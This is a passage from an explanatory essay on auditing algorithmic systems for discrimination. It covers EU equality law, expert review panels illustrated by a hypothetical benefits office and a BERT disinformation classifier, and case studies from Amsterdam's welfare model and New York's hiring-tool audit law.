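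Protecting algorithmic groups in law would also be difficult in practice. As Wachter acknowledges, such a group may have no stable comparison group that fares better. Almost every selection rule disadvantages someone, so if each of the benefits office's 1,200 combinations of features could count as a protected group, the office might have to defend hundreds of small differences. A duty to give every claimant a sound reason for a visit might protect claimants more directly.

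Open-ended equality clauses offer a middle course. Article 20 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights states that everyone is equal before the law and lists no grounds. Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights lists grounds but ends the list with "other status". Under such clauses, the 800 claimants could argue that the office treats them differently without good reason, even if they share no listed ground. But the Charter binds national authorities only when they implement EU law, so a purely national benefit rule could fall outside it. Article 14 applies only to the enjoyment of the Convention's other rights. A dispute with a private company is even harder to bring under either clause.

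Auditors should not conclude too quickly that a group is unprotected. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius give the example of Dutch insurers that charged drivers more if their house number included a letter, as in 4A. A rule that raises prices for people in flats may also raise them for poorer people, and in many countries income correlates with ethnic origin. Data on who is affected may therefore show that unfair treatment of an apparently random group is indirect discrimination.

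### How two Dutch agencies handle the uncertainty

Agencies have to apply this law long before a court rules on whether they did so correctly. Haitsma (2025), in *Addressing discrimination in algorithmic profiling*, used interviews and internal and public documents to study how two Dutch social security agencies deal with the risk of discrimination. The law requires the agencies to identify and reduce such risks but gives them limited guidance on how. They also face technical complexity, uncertain science and disagreement about what the legal standards mean.

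Haitsma recommends that agencies review simple selection rules as well as trained models. The student grant case supports this, since DUO's rule had only three inputs. He also wants agencies to involve scientists and clients and to learn from other agencies. Clients could, for example, tell the benefits office why young people in those two postcodes share homes, or what a home visit is like. The study covers only two agencies, so it cannot show how common good practice is or whether these arrangements reduce discrimination.

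## How people should review a flagged cluster

After a flag has passed the statistical checks, people still have to judge whether the disparity is acceptable and what the organisation should do about it. Algorithm Audit built this step into its Joint Fairness Assessment Method. In *An expert-led, deliberative audit informed by a quantitative bias scan*, Parie, Voogt and Persson describe a clustering tool that flags possible unfair treatment and a panel of experts who then discuss the flag in its social and legal context. Algorithm Audit calls its panels *normative advice commissions*. Any organisation could set up a similar *review panel*. The benefits office is a convenient example for working out the details.

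### Who sits on the panel

The office needs people who know the law, the statistics, the service and the experience of being a claimant. A panel of seven could have an independent chair, a discrimination lawyer, a statistician who did not run the audit, an official who carries out home visits, someone from a tenants' organisation and two claimants, at least one of whom should have lived in a shared home. The manager responsible for the program should answer the panel's questions but not vote, because the panel is judging the manager's work.

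The office should let other groups choose some of the seven members. A client council could nominate the claimants, and the tenants' organisation could choose its own representative. The office should pay anyone who isn't attending as part of their job, or only people who can afford to attend unpaid will come.

### What the panel receives

The output of a clustering tool is not enough to work from. According to OECD's *Unsupervised bias scan tool*, an entry in its catalogue, the tool's report presents the cluster with the highest bias and describes it by how its average features differ from everyone else's. Averages can mislead. The flagged cluster in the student grant audit had unusually many of both the youngest and the oldest students, so an average age would have described neither. The auditor should write a short brief in plain language instead:

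| Item | Brief for the benefits office |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Picked for a home visit this year |
| Size of the disparity | 30% in the cluster (48 of 160 held-out claimants), 8% outside it (147 of 1,840) |
| Uncertainty | 15 to 29 percentage points, with 95% confidence |
| People affected | 800 claimants, who got about 176 more visits than they would have at the ordinary rate |
| Extent of the search | Five clusters tested, with a correction for multiple tests |
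| Failed checks | 200 of the 800 people drop out of the cluster in some reruns |
| Description | Mostly people under 30 who share a home in two neighbouring postcodes |
| Not known | Ethnicity, and how often people in the cluster misreport |

The auditor should include the failed checks in the brief, even if they seem minor, because the panel needs them to judge how far to trust the description. The auditor should leave out any theory about why the disparity exists, so that panel members form their own views first.

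### What the panel decides

The panel should take its questions in a fixed order, because a debate about fairness is wasted if the difference is not real:

1. Is the difference real, and is it large enough to matter?
2. What does the outcome do to the people who experience it?
3. Could the people affected share a protected ground, and what data would settle that?
4. What is the rule for, what evidence supports it, and would something milder work?
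5. What should the office do, and by when?

The third and fourth questions follow the legal steps, but the panel can also object to a rule that a court would allow. The panel needs several possible findings to choose from, because having only "fair" and "unfair" would push it to decide before it has the facts.

| Result | When it fits | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Dismiss | The difference disappears in new data, or is below a limit set in advance | The auditor records the reason and tests again next year |
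| Gather data | A missing fact could change the decision | The office obtains it by a fixed date |
| Justify with conditions | Good evidence supports the rule, and milder options don't work | The office keeps the rule, with measurable limits and an expiry date |
| Change the system | A milder or better-aimed rule would serve the purpose | The office changes it and measures every group again |
| Stop it | The rule has no sound basis, or does too much harm | The office stops using it, and considers repairing past harm |

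The North office from the previous section would probably get "justify with conditions", because its visits found misreporting that a letter would have missed. The South office would have to change or stop its rule. If the panel chooses "gather data", it should also say whether the extra visits continue in the meantime, because otherwise it can use that option to avoid acting.

One named manager with the power to change the program should have to answer the panel's advice in writing within a set time. If the manager rejects the advice, the decision should go to the head of the office. The office remains legally responsible whatever the panel advises. It should publish the brief, the panel members' names and interests, the panel's reasons, any dissent and the manager's reply. It should leave out only details that could identify a claimant or expose the office's checks to abuse.

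An OECD paper on investigating algorithms similarly argues that audit rules should specify both the acceptable thresholds and the consequences when an audit finds a problem. It cites Meta's settlement with the US Department of Justice over housing adverts, which set performance thresholds for the company to meet.

### The disinformation classifier

Algorithm Audit demonstrated its method on a program that labels tweets as true or false. Its team trained the program itself, using the language model BERT and a public dataset called Twitter1516. OECD's *Higher-dimensional bias in a BERT-based disinformation classifier* (2024) describes two flagged clusters, one for each kind of mistake:

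| | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake | True content labelled false | False content labelled true |
| Users in the cluster | 249 | 46 |
| Reported disparity | 0.08 (8 percentage points) | 0.13 (13 percentage points) |
| Users more often affected | Verified, with more followers, engagement and links, fewer hashtags and shorter tweets | Unverified, with fewer followers, less engagement, more hashtags, shorter tweets and higher sentiment scores |

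The commission had six members, whom Parie and colleagues describe as four academic experts on fair AI and two civil society organisations working on disinformation. Algorithm Audit asked the commission four questions.

The first question was whether any of the features, alone or combined, were closely linked to a protected ground. The members found no direct link to the grounds in the European Convention on Human Rights and saw no immediate reason to suspect discrimination, but they warned that a verified profile or a large following could be a proxy for socio-economic status.

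Most members of the commission thought false positives were more harmful than false negatives, because they treat an author unfairly and restrict free expression. But the commission recommended concentrating on false negatives where human moderators check the flagged content. A moderator can correct a false positive before it does harm, but may never see a false post that the program has passed as true.

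The third question was whether the gaps of 8 and 13 points were justifiable. The fourth was whether the program could justifiably be too harsh on high-profile users and too lenient on others. The commission did not conclude that the gaps were unjustified. High-profile users can spread disinformation further, so closer scrutiny of them may be reasonable, although members were concerned about groups such as journalists. They would have been more worried if the program had been lenient towards high-profile users.

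The overall conclusion was that the risk of proxy discrimination was low and that the difference in treatment could be justified under certain conditions. A platform would have to set numerical limits on error rates, examine who is in each cluster, keep monitoring the results, explain its moderation and give users an accessible way to challenge decisions. The published answers contain no figures for those limits. No one had to meet the conditions, because the program was a demonstration, not a platform's own system.

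#### How strong the evidence was

None of the four questions asked whether the differences were real. For the smaller cluster, that should have come first. A gap of 13 points among 46 users amounts to six people. If the error rate in the cluster were 20%, the 95% margin of error would be

1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 46) ≈ 0.12,

or about 12 points either way. The true gap could therefore be close to zero, even before allowing for the fact that the auditors reported the worst cluster they found. The sample may also be smaller than it looks, because a false negative rate counts only users who posted false content. If that was half of the 46, the margin would be 16 points.

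The evidence for a disparity is stronger in the larger cluster. Its gap of 8 points, or about 20 users, exceeds the 5-point margin at the same illustrative error rate.

Parie and colleagues repeated the analysis with 162 combinations of settings, which produced more than 1,000 clustering results, and reached the same findings overall. This is useful evidence that the result does not depend on one lucky choice of settings. It does not protect against sampling error, because every run used the same data. If the program happened to misjudge six extra users, all 162 runs included those users.

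New data would be the proper test. Parie and colleagues call the bias statistically significant, but their summary mentions no held-out data. Holstege and colleagues later presented sample splitting as an improvement to the clustering method, so the earlier analysis probably didn't use it. The catalogue entry warns that noise can lead a commission to review an incorrect pattern, but only asserts that the dataset and algorithm were robust enough. On this evidence, "gather data" would have been a better answer for the 46 users than debating whether a 13-point difference is justifiable.

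### Do people read clusters correctly?

A panel can draw the wrong conclusion from a real disparity if its members misunderstand whom it affects. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested this with photographs in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* They trained a model to detect objects, including giraffes, trains and broccoli, and used two algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, to group photos on which it did badly into *slices*. For comparison, they also made slices from photos chosen at random from the model's mistakes.

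Fifteen computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning each looked at 12 slices and described where they thought the model failed, such as "broccoli on pizza". Three students saw each of the 60 slices, which gave 180 descriptions. The researchers then looked for other photos that matched each description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those photos was at least 20 percentage points lower than on photos of that object in general. They found too few photos to judge 44 of the descriptions.

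| Source of the slice | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Random mistakes | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |
| All | 51% (70 of 136) |

Only Domino's advantage over random mistakes was statistically significant. So the algorithms can help, but half of the explanations people gave for PlaneSpot's slices were wrong.

Descriptions that fitted the photos well were no more likely to be correct. When at least 15 of the 20 photos on screen matched the student's description, the description was right 60% of the time, compared with 61% for the two algorithms overall. This is probably because the algorithms pick out mistakes. If a model fails on a few photos of giraffes behind trees, an algorithm may group exactly those photos, leading the viewer to conclude that trees are the problem even though the model gets most such photos right.

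The three students also often disagreed. They all gave the same description for only 25% of the algorithms' slices, and gave three different ones for 30%. So even if one panel member explains a cluster confidently, another might have explained it differently.

The participants were students looking at photos on their own, so the percentages will not carry over to a panel reading a table about claimants. Clusters formed only from features should also be less prone to collecting unrepresentative mistakes. But Johnson and colleagues advise users to check their explanations and suggest that tools show them counter-examples, and this remedy suits both settings.

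At the benefits office, the auditor can turn each description into a rule and apply it to the whole file. Suppose a panel member describes the cluster as "young people in shared homes". Another 700 claimants under 30 share homes in other postcodes, where the program picks people at the ordinary 8%. That description covers 1,500 people with a visit rate of 20%, while the correct one, which includes the two postcodes, covers 800 people with a rate of 30%. Without this check, the panel might recommend a change for nearly twice as many people as the program disadvantages.

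### Which harms do people notice?

A panel also has to judge who might be harmed and how much it matters. In *Beyond Bias Detection*, Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) studied how members of the public make these judgements. They recruited 110 people online and showed each up to three of 13 government systems, such as programs that allocate housing or detect immigration fraud. Participants rated the risk of a mistake, named groups that might suffer, and chose which groups to prioritise. The researchers compared the answers with their own list of groups at risk.

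Most participants (81.5%) named at least one group on the researchers' list, but on average they found only 52% of the listed groups. They named race and national origin at least 86% of the time when the researchers had listed them, but gender 50% of the time, age 43% and parental status 29%. A panel at the benefits office could easily spend its whole meeting on ethnicity and never ask whether the visits fall on single parents. A checklist of groups would help, and Jackson and colleagues suggest one.

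Participants' risk ratings rose with the researchers' severity ratings, so the participants' judgements were not arbitrary. But the link was modest, at 0.14 points on a five-point scale for each step in severity.

The study also reports a gap between noticing a harm and giving it priority. Participants mentioned veterans and parents more readily as possible victims than as people whom designers should put first, and the reverse was true for poorer people. The evidence for this is weak, because the standardised residuals were at most about 1.5, below the value of 2 that analysts usually treat as notable.

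Another result is a better warning for people who write panel questions. Ninety per cent of participants agreed that AI should consider people's needs and well-being, yet 49.5% agreed that algorithms should focus only on their main goals and not consider those needs. If everyone answered both questions, at least 39% agreed with both statements, which contradict each other. A general question such as "Should the program be fair?" won't help a panel decide. It is harder to give a careless answer to a specific question, such as "Should the office keep making 176 extra visits a year to these 800 people, given what those visits find?"

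The participants had no personal stake in the systems and worked alone, so the study shows what individuals can do without help or pressure from a group. The instructions also featured a fictional social worker who cared about housing and jobs, which may have steered participants towards those concerns.

### Amsterdam: bias as one reason to stop

What happens after a review depends on whether anyone has agreed to act on it. The City of Amsterdam tried to build a model to pick welfare applications for investigation. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, reject a higher share of those investigated, avoid bias against vulnerable groups and do better than its caseworkers. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* uses the city's documents and tests the city ran for the journalists to reconstruct what happened.

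Amsterdam knew applicants' nationality, gender and age, so it could compare groups directly without clustering. It still had to choose a measure. The original model gave these results:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
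| Wrongly flagged, of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures and better on the last. The city chose the second because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. A review panel should make this choice openly, before anyone knows which measure makes the system look good.

The city then reweighted its training data to reduce the bias by nationality, and the gap almost vanished on past applications. But the bias against parents grew on another measure, the false positive rate. Any "change the system" decision therefore requires rechecking every group, including those the change didn't target.

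From June to August 2023, the city used the new model on all incoming applications. The bias came back in the opposite direction. Dutch applicants were now more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and women were 22% more likely than men. The model also increased the number of investigations, but the chance that an investigation found something barely changed. In late November 2023, the city announced that it was shelving the pilot.

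The model also failed at its main job, so bias alone might not have ended the project. But the city had set its aims in advance, tested the model on live cases for a limited period and was willing to stop. Before the pilot, it ran a test that had no consequences for applicants, a safeguard other organisations could copy. Lighthouse Reports cautions about the figures, because the city could not fully reproduce its results when it reran the analysis.

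### New York: publishing the numbers

New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit and publish a summary. For each sex and racial group, the summary gives the *impact ratio*, which is the group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. The law does not require employers to act on the result.

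*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) covers all 116 audits the researchers could find up to early November 2024. In 53% of them, at least one ratio was below 0.8, the warning level under the four-fifths rule. The researchers knew of no enforcement action by the city agency responsible for Local Law 144. Separate anti-discrimination law still applies, but Local Law 144 doesn't require employers to find out why a ratio is low, so an employer can publish the audit without investigating further.

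The ratios were often uncertain too, because 83% of the audits lacked race or sex data for some applicants. Suppose a tool selects 40 of 100 applicants from one group and half of the applicants from the most-selected group, for a ratio of 0.8. If another 50 applicants of unrecorded race all belonged to the first group, its selection rate could be anywhere from 27% (40 of 150) to 60% (90 of 150), and the ratio anywhere from 0.53 to 1.2. Under the extreme assumption that all applicants with missing data belonged to one group, 70% of the ratios that Gerchick and colleagues examined could have been below 0.8. If those applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the figure would be 28%.

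Some audits would have given a panel no information. One type of "test data" consisted of fake scores from a random number generator. One auditor stated whether tools had "passed" its standards, and the researchers found no published audit in which the auditor had failed a tool.

Gerchick and colleagues recommend that audit reports state who reviewed the results, how the organisation makes decisions about bias and whom to contact. They also want future laws to require action and enforce it. In Amsterdam, for example, measuring a disparity was useful because people who could stop the model had to decide what to do next.

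### Objections to panels

Whoever chooses the experts can influence the answer. Ada Lovelace Institute's *Code & conduct* (2024) points out that there is no agreed definition of an independent auditor, and the same problem applies to panel members. The disinformation case had more than 20 endorsements, including those of Selma Muhammad, whose experiments had recommended the tool's clustering method, and Floris Holstege, who later led a paper on the tool. Their support is not outside confirmation, though their expertise is relevant. Letting different organisations nominate members and publishing the members' interests reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Leaving the review to the organisation's own staff would probably be worse. The Ada Lovelace Institute finds that independent audits tend to be of higher quality than internal ones, although outsiders often struggle to get the data they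 need.

The people affected are often missing from the review. In the European AI & Society Fund's *Interview with Algorithm Audit*, Algorithm Audit's staff say that its commissions include people subject to the algorithm, developers and civil society, and they call for compulsory stakeholder panels. But the six places on the disinformation commission went to academics and civil society organisations. Its members may well have used Twitter, but none represented the users in either flagged cluster.

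People with no AI training may be able to help review a flagged cluster, even though the subject is technical. In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026) asked 18 such people what fairness meant to them in credit decisions. In sessions of about 95 minutes, with explanations and a prototype tool, the participants turned their ideas into criteria precise enough for a computer to check. One participant wanted to know how often the model gave a good rating to foreign workers who had paid late in the past but were in fact good borrowers. Researchers helped throughout and programmed some criteria themselves, so a review panel would need similar support. The study doesn't show that the resulting criteria were wise.

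Jackson and colleagues found no significant link between participants' demographics and their risk ratings, and conclude that good deliberation matters more than demographic representation. That conclusion goes too far for a panel reviewing a real cluster, because the study's participants were judging systems that did not affect them. A claimant on the panel who has had a home visit knows things that the other members do not.

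Panels usually can't force anyone to follow their advice. The DRCF, a forum of UK regulators, noted in 2022 that an audit without agreed standards can provide advice but not assurance. Algorithm Audit accepts much of this, and said in an interview that it cannot certify an algorithm as "ok" because no established criteria exist. It publishes its advice under the name *algoprudence* so that others can learn from, challenge and reuse it. Some of that advice applies elsewhere, such as its warning that postcodes and types of SIM card can be proxies for ethnicity, but a judgement that an 8-point gap is tolerable on Twitter does not apply to home visits. Publication also puts some pressure on the organisation, but New York's experience suggests that this is not enough. Requiring the organisation to reply in writing, and allowing a regulator to ask for the reply, would give the panel more influence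 while leaving the decision with people who are legally accountable.

The time a review takes is a fair concern, but it is manageable. If seven members each spend ten hours on a case, the review takes 70 hours. By comparison, if each home visit takes two hours, the 176 extra visits take 352 hours every year. It still makes no sense to use a full panel for every flag. The auditor and one outside reviewer could dismiss flags that fail on held-out data or are below the agreed limit, and publish a list of what they dismissed.

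Most troublingly, a panel may make a disparity look legitimate. Intelligent people can find a reason for almost any pattern, and an organisation can then cite their approval. The Ada Lovelace Institute warns that audits have a long history of serving as regulatory arbitrage, a way of meeting the letter of the rules while avoiding their purpose. The disinformation case shows how easily this can happen even in good faith. The wide reach of high-profile users is a reason to check their posts more carefully, but it doesn't justify labelling more of their true posts false, which was the disparity flagged. The justification also came after the fact, since nobody had designed the program to be stricter with these users.

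A panel can guard against this by asking for the justification before it sees the flag. The benefits office would have to write down why its program uses age, postcode and household type, and what evidence would show that it was wrong. If the office claimed that young people in shared homes misreport more often, the panel could set a test in advance, such as requiring random visits to find misreporting at least twice as often inside the cluster as outside it. One member should be assigned to argue against whatever explanation the others find convincing. If the office has no evidence yet, the panel should not accept a plausible story instead, and the office should stop the extra visits until it has evidence.
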